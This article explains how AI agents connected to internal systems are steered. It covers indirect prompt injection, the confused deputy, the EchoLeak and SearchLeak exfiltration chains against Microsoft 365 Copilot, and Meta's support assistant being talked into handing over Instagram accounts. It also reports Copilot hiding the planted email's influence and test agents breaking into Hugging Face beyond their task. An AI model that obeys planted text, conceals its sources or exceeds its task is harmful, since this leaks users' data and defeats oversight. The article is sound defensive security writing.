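# Manipulating AI systems to reach the internal systems they are connected to

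## Steering what an AI system does, not only what it says

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like search a company's files or send an email. Companies give agents these tools so that staff and customers can ask in ordinary language for work that used to require several programs and someone who knew how to operate them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software. A growing share of those tools take actions.

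An agent's connected systems are the internal resources it can read or change through its tools, and each connection comes with permissions. For example, an agent that answers questions about pay must be able to read pay records. Someone who can influence that agent may be able to use its access without stealing a password or breaking into the database. Steering means causing an AI system to take actions that serve an attacker in this way.

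### How text becomes action

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out any actions.

Suppose an assistant for a company's human resources (HR) department has tools to search the staff handbook, open documents such as CVs and leave forms, query the salary table, and send email. An employee asks how much carer's leave she has. The application gathers the text the model will work from, called the context. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's question. The model responds with a structured request that names the handbook search and includes a search phrase. The application runs the search, adds the result to the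 context and calls the model again. The model then either requests another tool or writes the answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's own models, where it can also repeat for as many calls as the task requires.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the cycle into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

The action *a* at step *t* is sampled from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of every earlier action and its result, and any memory *M* that persists between sessions. The expression does not distinguish instructions from text the assistant is only meant to read. If the assistant opens a document at the third step, the document's text helps determine the tool call at the fourth.

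In the most common arrangement, the company's own code executes each request, so the company can check it first. Some tools run elsewhere, however. Anthropic executes web searches and certain code on its own servers, and several rounds of searching and reading can pass before the company's application receives a response. Surapani and colleagues use the tool call as their unit of analysis because it is the point at which a written plan starts to affect another system.

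Suppose somebody has manipulated the HR assistant. If it tells the employee that she has five days of carer's leave when the handbook gives her ten, that is manipulated output. The harm depends on someone believing the answer and acting on it, and anyone who checks the handbook can correct it. If the assistant instead queries the salary table, that is manipulated behaviour. The query has already run by the time anyone reads the reply, which may still be an accurate answer about carer's leave.

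The model generated text in both versions, but the application displayed one piece of text and executed the other with the company's permissions. A check that looks only at the assistant's answers can therefore pass every one of them even when the assistant has opened the salary table. Manipulated answers can still do damage, and they often occur together with manipulated actions. If the attacker is the person in the chat, the assistant can open the table and then print the figures in its reply, which completes the theft. An attacker who is somewhere else also needs a way to exfiltrate the data, meaning to move it to a place the attacker can read. In this example, the email tool would work.

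### Direct manipulation and indirect prompt injection

In direct manipulation, the attacker converses with the system. An employee who wants to know what her colleagues earn asks for the salary table, perhaps claiming to have just joined the payroll team. The request need not contain anything that a model's safety training would flag, because the head of payroll could send the same words for good reason. Siu and colleagues distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to extract content that the model should refuse to everyone, and they note that an agent that resists jailbreaks may still fail against direct manipulation. In their example, a developer tells a customer service agent never to reveal the company's pricing algorithms, and a customer asks it to disregard that instruction and explain them. The same question might be legitimate if it came from an internal auditor.

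Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for cases where the attacker never talks to the system, but plants the text in material that the system will read later while working for somebody else. Before that, researchers had assumed for a while that the person typing was the only attacker to worry about.

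Job applications are an obvious place to hide instructions for an AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiting system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. That candidate wants to manipulate the system's output to get a good score. If the system had the HR assistant's tools, a candidate could instead use a hidden line to make it look up the salary table and email it to an outside address. The candidate would need no account at the company, because a recruiter could unknowingly trigger the attack by asking for a summary of the week's applications.

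Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant, on code-completion engines, and on applications they built for the purpose. They listed several ways to deliver planted text, such as publishing it on a web page that a search would retrieve or emailing it to an assistant that reads the inbox. In the Edge browser, invisible text on a web page still influenced the chat assistant in the sidebar. They compared having a model process untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program, because the text can control whether and how the application calls other services. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, since the model could work out the intermediate steps.

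These qualitative demonstrations on early 2023 models showed that the attack was possible, but did not measure how often it succeeds. Greshake and colleagues also wrote that attackers might in future exploit personal assistants that read email, access private data and send messages. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made that possibility concrete in 2025.

Criminals who persuade a model to attack outside targets pose a different problem, because they are using the model as their own tool and it doesn't give them anyone else's permissions. Agents can also exceed their task without an attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident and reported on it that August.

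### Why a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Developers commonly try to stop planted text from steering a model by putting retrieved documents between markers and telling the model to treat everything between them as information only. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this labelling useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

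A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It uses the same conversion table for all text, so the word "send" starts out as the same vector whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a candidate's CV. Both then pass through the same layers of computation. A label such as "untrusted document" is also made of tokens. It adds evidence about where the text came from, but everything else in the context also affects the model's output.

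Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. They ask how well even the best possible classifier could tell, from a model's internal vectors alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

P* = ½ (1 − TV)

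where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie. It is 0 when they produce identical distributions of vectors, and the classifier can then do no better than a coin toss. It is 1 when the distributions never overlap, and only then does the error fall to zero. Since instructions and documents share a vocabulary, their initial vectors must overlap, so perfect separation at that level is impossible.

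How much this proves depends on what happens deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap exists there too, citing published attacks in which meaningless strings of characters flip a model from refusing to complying. The formula also doesn't show how large the error is, and a model that confused its sources once in a billion documents would satisfy it. Even that rate would be little comfort against an attacker, because an average over typical documents doesn't measure how the model handles a document written to be misread. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If a system decides what counts as a command by looking at content, and the attacker writes the content, then the attacker can in principle write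 something that passes. Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof, and they claim only that such a system can't guarantee protection, so training may still make attacks much rarer.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine leading models of the time. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data, and neither careful prompting nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds and much less from its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

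Even a perfect boundary would not solve the problem, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who says "follow this recipe" and wants the assistant to act on the line about the oven temperature, although a stranger wrote it. Similarly, an HR assistant that helps someone file an expense claim has to follow the steps in the expenses policy. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as an instruction that both comes from a source the system has not authenticated and results in an action that does not serve the user's task.

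This definition is better than "any command in a document", but it excludes one of Siu and colleagues' own examples. In that example, a cooking assistant ordering ingredients reads a line on the recipe page naming a particular payment card, and pays with that card. They count this as a violation, since only the user may choose how to pay. Yet paying serves the shopping task, so the case fails the second condition and does not qualify as an injection. An attacker would benefit from the same ambiguity by keeping the planted request close to what the user asked for. The definition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing which piece of text caused an action. Siu and colleagues describe that as an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

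### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Security engineers have seen this kind of confusion before, in SQL injection attacks. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. An attacker types SQL commands into a web form, for example in the name field, and a carelessly written application passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

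David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests that both can be fixed the same way. A database engine is designed to handle commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to prefer its developer's instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest defence, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

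Bhattarai and Vu draw on the same history. They argue that engineers solved SQL injection and several other flaws by changing the architecture, not by making the interpreter cleverer, and that agents need the same treatment. Although this looks like the opposite of David C's position, both hold that the model itself will not supply the boundary, and both want fixed rules in ordinary software to limit which actions can go through. They disagree about how much that achieves. Bhattarai and Vu promise a guarantee that the software will block forbidden actions, while David C speaks of reducing likelihood and impact, and advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

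Some researchers would rather change the model. Pant and colleagues list designs their proof does not cover, including separate processing paths for trusted and untrusted text and hard limits on which parts of the input can influence a decision to act. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build the separation of instructions and data into the architecture. Such a design could weaken David C's argument about next tokens, but it would still have to handle the recipe, where the user wants some of the data to count as instructions.

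### The confused deputy

David C's alternative to the SQL comparison is the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that somebody induces to use its legitimate permissions for a person who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in a protected system directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the file because it had permission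 to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company granted the extra permission. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given request.

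An HR assistant can be in exactly this position. Many agents run under a service identity, an account belonging to the agent itself with its own permissions. Suppose the assistant's account can read the salary table, because the payroll team uses the assistant too. An ordinary employee has no access to the table but can chat with the assistant. Siu and colleagues, whose own example is an employee asking to see everyone's salary, state the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of who may access what. An action is a confused-deputy attack when it reaches a resource for which

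(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

A user can exploit an agent that has access to a resource that the user cannot access. A plain request is enough if the agent carries it out. A company can look for such gaps before an attack by comparing users' permissions with the agent's, without testing the model.

Hardy's colleagues responded with a new system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler specify that it was opening a file on the customer's authority. The request to open the billing file would then fail. The equivalent for agents is delegated identity, in which the agent acts with the permissions of the user it serves. When the employee asks for the salary table, the query reaches the database under her name and the database rejects it, even if her story about joining payroll got the model to send it.

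Suppose the head of payroll now uses the same assistant, under delegated identity, to summarise a batch of job applications, and one CV contains the hidden line asking for the salary table. The assistant queries the table in the name of the head of payroll, who is allowed to see it, so the database returns it. This time the person without access is the candidate who wrote the line. In the notation above, (user, resource) ∈ R but (author, resource) ∉ R, and the database checks only the user. It receives a valid request from a valid account, with nothing to connect the request to a CV.

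Siu and colleagues classify this case as indirect prompt injection and reserve "confused deputy" for cases where the user lacks access. Surapani and colleagues call it a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content is acted on with the user's authority. They describe the problem with two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. An email inbox appears in both, as a resource that needs protecting and as a source of text from strangers. Delegated identity fixes the authority graph, so the problem with the head of payroll's query appears only in the content graph.

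The assistant can't simply switch hats again and act on the candidate's authority while it deals with the CV, because with present methods nobody can reliably tell whether a query follows from the user's question or from the CV. The hat-switching call worked because a programmer knew on whose behalf each line of the compiler was writing, and an agent has no such lines. The surrounding software can apply a cruder rule, which David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule the assistant loses access to the salary table as soon as it opens the CV. The head of payroll can then no longer ask it how a candidate's expected pay compares with that of current staff, though she may have wanted the assistant for that purpose. Designs that enforce permissions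 outside the model differ largely in how they handle this limitation.

Hardy came to think that switching hats was the wrong fix, since some applications soon needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise a program to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so there would be no file name to swap for another. OpenAI's guide includes advice with a similar effect, which is that developers should not have the model fill in arguments the application already knows. For example, a refund tool should take no order number if the code can supply it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also helps with security. If a payslip tool takes no employee name and always returns the payslip of whoever has logged in, planted text cannot make it return someone else's.

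Delegated identity limits the damage that planted text can do. An agent's reach is everything it can read or change, directly or through later steps, once someone steers it. If an ordinary employee opens the doctored CV, the assistant's reach under delegated identity is only what she could have seen herself, whereas under a service identity it includes the whole salary table. The protection is weakest for users with the widest access. It also requires a user. An agent that sorts incoming applications overnight has no user whose permissions it can use, so it needs a service identity, and apart from its developer's words, it reads only the applicants' that night.

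## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email that could reach internal files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own material. When someone asks about a project, Copilot searches the emails, files and Teams chats they can open, adds what it finds to the model's context, and writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). More than 10,000 businesses had built Copilot into their work by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

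Only employees can ask their company's Copilot questions, but anyone can email those employees. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email from outside could cause Copilot to pass internal data to the sender. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives Aim Labs' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, wrote an academic case study that relies on Aim Labs' findings.

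### From the inbox to the model

The attack began with a long email that looked like ordinary office correspondence. Microsoft runs such text through classifiers, programs trained to recognise prompt injection, before it reaches the model. They let this email through because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the employee rather than to an AI system. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since attackers can phrase an injection in many ways. More examples would help only partly, because ordinary work emails also contain instructions, such as a manager's "please pull together the contract figures". A classifier that blocked every message of that kind would block much of a company's mail.

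The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into a vector and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. An email about a single subject would therefore surface only when someone asked about that subject. Aim Labs covered many everyday workplace topics in one message so that different parts would match different questions. Ravia says his team assumed that Copilot retrieves text this way, because the details of its search engine are not public. In their tests, Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics. He reports no success rate, so it is unclear how many ordinary questions would have set off the attack.

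Copilot placed the retrieved email in the same context as the company's internal files, with no safeguard separating them. Reddy and Gujral consider this a failure of least privilege, because text from an outside sender did not need to be alongside confidential documents while the model generated its response.

The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address in the reply. Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the employee that a stranger's message had influenced the reply. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

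### How displaying an answer sent data out

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. Aim Labs used the display of Copilot's answer, because just displaying text can make a computer do other things.

A web page includes an image by giving its address, and the browser requests the image from that address as soon as it displays the page. The address can contain extra text, which the server records. If a model writes an image address that contains a line from a confidential file, displaying the answer sends that line to whoever runs the server. This method, exfiltration through rendered content, does not require the employee to click anything, and the employee sees at most a broken image.

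Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links and images pointing to outside addresses before showing an answer. However, the filter recognised only the usual notation and missed an equivalent one. That gap was enough for Aim Labs to show the employee a link that would leak data if she clicked it. They wanted to use an image instead, because the browser would load it without a click.

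The browser at first blocked the request to the attacker's server. Microsoft had given Copilot's page a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. The list included many of Microsoft's own services, some of which will fetch a web address on request. Aim Labs first found a SharePoint service that would do this, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the data still in the address. The policy didn't block this second request because it came from Microsoft's servers, and the policy applied only to the browser's connections.

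The data would have stayed inside the company if the link filter had recognised both notations or the Teams service had blocked requests to arbitrary addresses, though the model could still have followed the email's instructions.

### Why the permission checks did not help

Copilot works under delegated identity, so it cannot show an employee a file she could not open herself. EchoLeak did not break this rule, because the employee was allowed to read everything in Copilot's context, including the internal files and the attacker's email, which was addressed to her.

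Of the two confused-deputy forms, this is the one in which the user has access to the data but whoever wrote the planted text does not. Copilot's system checked whether the employee could read the data and, separately, whether the browser could load an image from Teams, and both checks passed. It did not check whether the person who wrote the instruction was allowed to see the data, or whether the data should go into an image address.

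Ravia writes that the chain could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee could open more than this context contained. A question about parental leave might have brought far fewer secrets into it than one about a planned acquisition. But an attacker might not have had to wait for the right question. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows Copilot reading an email and following its instructions to search for other messages containing sign-in codes.

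Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. A company could still have reduced the damage by restricting what its employees could open. Many organisations share files more widely than they intend, and Copilot's search makes forgotten files easy to find, both for employees and for anyone manipulating their Copilot.

### What "LLM scope violation" means

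Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, text from outside the organisation referred to data from inside it. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges that gains access to protected files by running another program that has more privileges.

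Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is a case of indirect prompt injection, but thinks that category is too broad to help build defences. He compares it to the buffer overflow, a family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they developed a specific protection against them. Ravia hopes a narrower name will lead to specific defences here too. His employer sold protection against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a separate threat.

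Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog note on Ravia's article, doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He attributes it to a long-known problem, that models cannot distinguish tokens by their source.

The term does draw attention to whether outside text is drawing on inside data, which a filter for suspicious phrases would miss. But that also happens in legitimate work. Suppose a customer emails to ask when her order will arrive, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot has to let the customer's email determine which internal record it looks up. Aim Labs' definition distinguishes this from EchoLeak by the user's explicit consent, but the employee never explicitly consented to that particular lookup. A protection built on the definition would have to infer what the employee meant to allow. Stack protection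 is much simpler, because it only checks whether a known value in memory has changed.

### The severity score and the fix

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a severity score from standard judgments about a flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's judgments. Microsoft judged that an attacker could work over a network without an account, special conditions or any action by the victim. In ruling out victim action, Microsoft counted the employee's question to Copilot as ordinary use and not as part of the attack. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the effect on data integrity as low, with no effect on availability. It also marked the scope as changed, meaning the damage extends beyond the component that contains the flaw.

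The formula is sensitive to such choices. Intruder's vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists a score of 7.5 for the same flaw, with the scope unchanged and no effect on integrity. Both scores reflect that a stranger could read confidential data, but neither measures how likely an attack was.

Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it for everyone at once and customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Aim Labs withheld the details until the fix was in place. Aim Labs disclosed them on 11 June. About four months passed between Aim Labs' report to Microsoft and the fix, during which customers were exposed to a flaw they did not know about and could not have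 repaired themselves.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft changed Copilot to remove images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They write that the patches also reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using external communications in some settings. This option addresses the cause more directly, but when companies use it, Copilot would ignore emails from customers and suppliers even if an employee needed it to read them.

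Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The company also told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the servers, so it was in the best position to know. Outsiders would have struggled to check, since the attack needed no malware or stolen login, and an employee who noticed a broken image would have had little reason to report it.

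### Whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind

Ravia calls EchoLeak, as far as his team knows, the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to result in "concrete cybersecurity damage". A zero-click attack works without the victim opening a file or following a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported the discovery as a world first. Reddy and Gujral go further and describe it as the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. By their own account, though, only researchers ran the attack, so it was a real-world case in the sense that the product was real and widely used.

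Willison sees EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already found in "a dozen different products". In those attacks, planted instructions made a system read private data and put it into a link, which leaked the data when someone clicked it. He also treats EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

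Microsoft's own products are evidence for his view. Rehberger's post mentions that in 2023 Bing Chat, as Microsoft's consumer assistant was then called, loaded images without a click, and that Microsoft fixed this after he reported it. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, the researcher Michael Bargury presented an attack in which hidden text in an email made Copilot leak data. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Willison describes a video in which this attack starts when the user asks Copilot to summarise the email.

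Ravia anticipates part of this objection, writing that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious item or strictly limited what the attacker could take. Bargury's demonstration fits the first description, because the user had to ask about the email. In EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked about other things, the data was sent out without a click, and the attacker could choose anything in the context. Aim Labs' narrow claim, about this combination in a major product, is consistent with the earlier cases. Its claim to have found a new kind of attack is much weaker, because researchers had already demonstrated the separate parts, two of them on Microsoft assistants. Microsoft had stopped automatic image loading from leaking data in one assistant and had to do the same in another two years later.

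### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a search phrase in its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated the phrase as a prompt and acted on it immediately. If an employee clicked a link that an attacker had prepared, Copilot carried out the attacker's instructions as though the employee had typed them.

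In its demonstration, Varonis instructed Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into an image address. A Microsoft safeguard converted image markup in answers into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer as Copilot writes it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy again allowed requests to a Microsoft service, in this case Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. When Bing's servers requested the image, they passed the subject line to the attacker's server.

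Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the victim to click a link. But the link led to a Microsoft domain, so neither a careful employee nor a link-scanning tool had an obvious reason to distrust it. SearchLeak also depended less on luck. EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked a question that brought up the attacker's email, and it could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment. With SearchLeak, the attacker chose the search and could reach whatever Copilot could find for that employee, including messages, meeting details, and files on SharePoint and OneDrive. Varonis warns that subject lines often contain security codes, which an attacker could use to take over accounts. The demonstration extracted a subject line containing such a code. The longer list of what an attacker could steal is a reasonable inference from Copilot's permissions.

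Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw "Critical" but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action needed from customers. The inputs to the score are the same as in the 7.5 version of EchoLeak's score, except that the victim has to click, which lowers the score by one point. The rest of the gap to EchoLeak's 9.3 score comes from Microsoft's different judgments about scope and integrity, although both flaws let a stranger read company data through the same product.

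### What the recurrence says about fixing one route at a time

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that also began with a prompt inside a Microsoft link. Copilot Personal had a safeguard against putting private details into web requests, but it covered only the initial request. The attacker's server could then keep sending new instructions based on the data it had already received, even if the victim closed the tab. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), and Varonis said at the time that the attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis researchers later tried a prompt inside a link on the enterprise search page and were surprised that it worked there too.

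The exit through Bing was also foreseeable. Ravia's 2025 article lists the domains from which Copilot's page could load images, and Bing is among them. After the route through Teams was closed, an attacker could still look for another service on the list that would fetch an outside address, and Varonis found one a year later. Varonis now advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches outside addresses as a possible way out for data, and to clean up a model's output as the browser displays it, not afterwards.

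Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another way Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data, through a feature for previewing web content. Microsoft has since patched that flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records a Copilot flaw that Microsoft disclosed in October 2025, with the same 9.3 severity score as EchoLeak, based on the same scoring inputs. The entry describes the flaw only as command injection that discloses information, so it is unclear whether it involved a similar attack chain.

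Fixing individual routes has some value. SearchLeak needed three separate weaknesses, and Varonis says that removing any one of them would have broken the chain. Simple attempts to leak data had stopped working on Copilot by 2025, so researchers had to look for unusual notations and obscure services. Each repair reached every customer at once, and none of these accounts reports a criminal using the flaws. But fixing one weakness leaves the other parts of the chain available for another attack. Microsoft's repairs to EchoLeak dealt with text arriving by email and data leaving through Teams, but Copilot could still follow a stranger's instructions with an employee's permissions.

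Broader fixes also have gaps. Reddy and Gujral propose marking text from outside senders so that the model does not treat it as instructions. Even if a model always followed these marks, they would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text arrived where the user's own request normally goes. Microsoft could also stop Copilot's answers from loading any remote image, which would have closed both the Teams and Bing exits, but answers would then lose useful pictures.

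That would not have stopped Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an attack on Copilot Personal that also needed one click. It took data from email accounts and other services the victim had connected, and sent it out through Copilot's own tool for reading web pages, without using an image. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026, seven months after patching Reprompt in the same product.

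## Meta's support assistant: a conversation that changed who controlled an account

In spring 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by opening a chat with Meta's support assistant and asking for control of them. This was direct manipulation, because the attackers made the request themselves rather than planting text for the assistant to find. Unlike the attacks on Copilot, which copied information out of a company, these attacks changed who controlled the accounts.

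Meta had been moving account support to AI for some months. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta said it was testing an assistant on Facebook that could help people recover an account or change their settings. It rolled the assistant out more widely on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. In the announcement, Meta (2026) said the assistant could reset passwords on Facebook and that such actions would come to Instagram "in the future". But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

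Letting those people back in, known as account recovery, is hard to automate because the person asking has usually lost the password or device that would prove who they are. It could also take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system to recover a locked Instagram account, according to a security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site.

### From a chat to a new password

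According to Krebs, instructions for taking over accounts began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, along with a video posted by pro-Iranian hackers. In the video, the attacker uses a VPN to make his connection appear to come from near the account owner's home town. He starts a password reset, chooses to chat with the assistant, and asks it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets him set a new password. TechCrunch found that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (Paganini, 2026).

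The VPN mattered because Meta treated location as a sign of who was asking. Meta said in its December post that its systems had become better at recognising an owner's usual device and familiar locations. But a matching location is weak evidence of ownership, since anyone who knows roughly where the owner lives can fake it with a VPN.

The one-time code only showed that the person in the chat could read the new mailbox, which was the attacker's own, so the attacker could pass this check without faking anything. If Meta had sent the code to the address already on file, entering it correctly would have been evidence that the person controlled the owner's email.

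The apparent victims include John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks, also names the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017 until somebody used it to post a pro-Iranian image. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that the attacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

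Other attackers wanted money. Short usernames from Instagram's early days sell as collectibles, and the hackers behind the video claimed the names taken this way were worth more than half a million dollars.

### How many accounts, and for how long

The most detailed account of the cause is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. In it, Meta calls the system High Touch Support and describes it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives Meta's reported total of 20,225 people.

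In its letter, Meta says it counted 37 Nebraska users as affected because their passwords had been reset through the tool, an unauthorised person had probably entered their accounts, and they had no two-factor authentication (2FA). 2FA requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek also treats the total as an upper bound.

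The Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It does not explain what happened on 17 April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, so the exposure may have begun earlier. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates both the wave of prominent takeovers and an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Meta gave its date in a formal notice to regulators, which is a reason to prefer it.

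Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had read. They could have seen information including direct messages, dates of birth, phone numbers and which other services the owner had linked. The assistant could expose all of this without opening any messages, because it could cause Meta to send a link that let someone else into the account.

### Whether the fix held

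According to the letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the flaw had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts again. On 1 June its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had resolved the issue.

The next day, more users said they had lost their accounts. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reported that members of a Telegram channel were advertising usernames for sale and claiming the method still worked. TechCrunch cautioned that it was hard to know whether all these takeovers involved the same technique. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported a claim from Telegram that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that anyone able to write a script could still reach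 the assistant.

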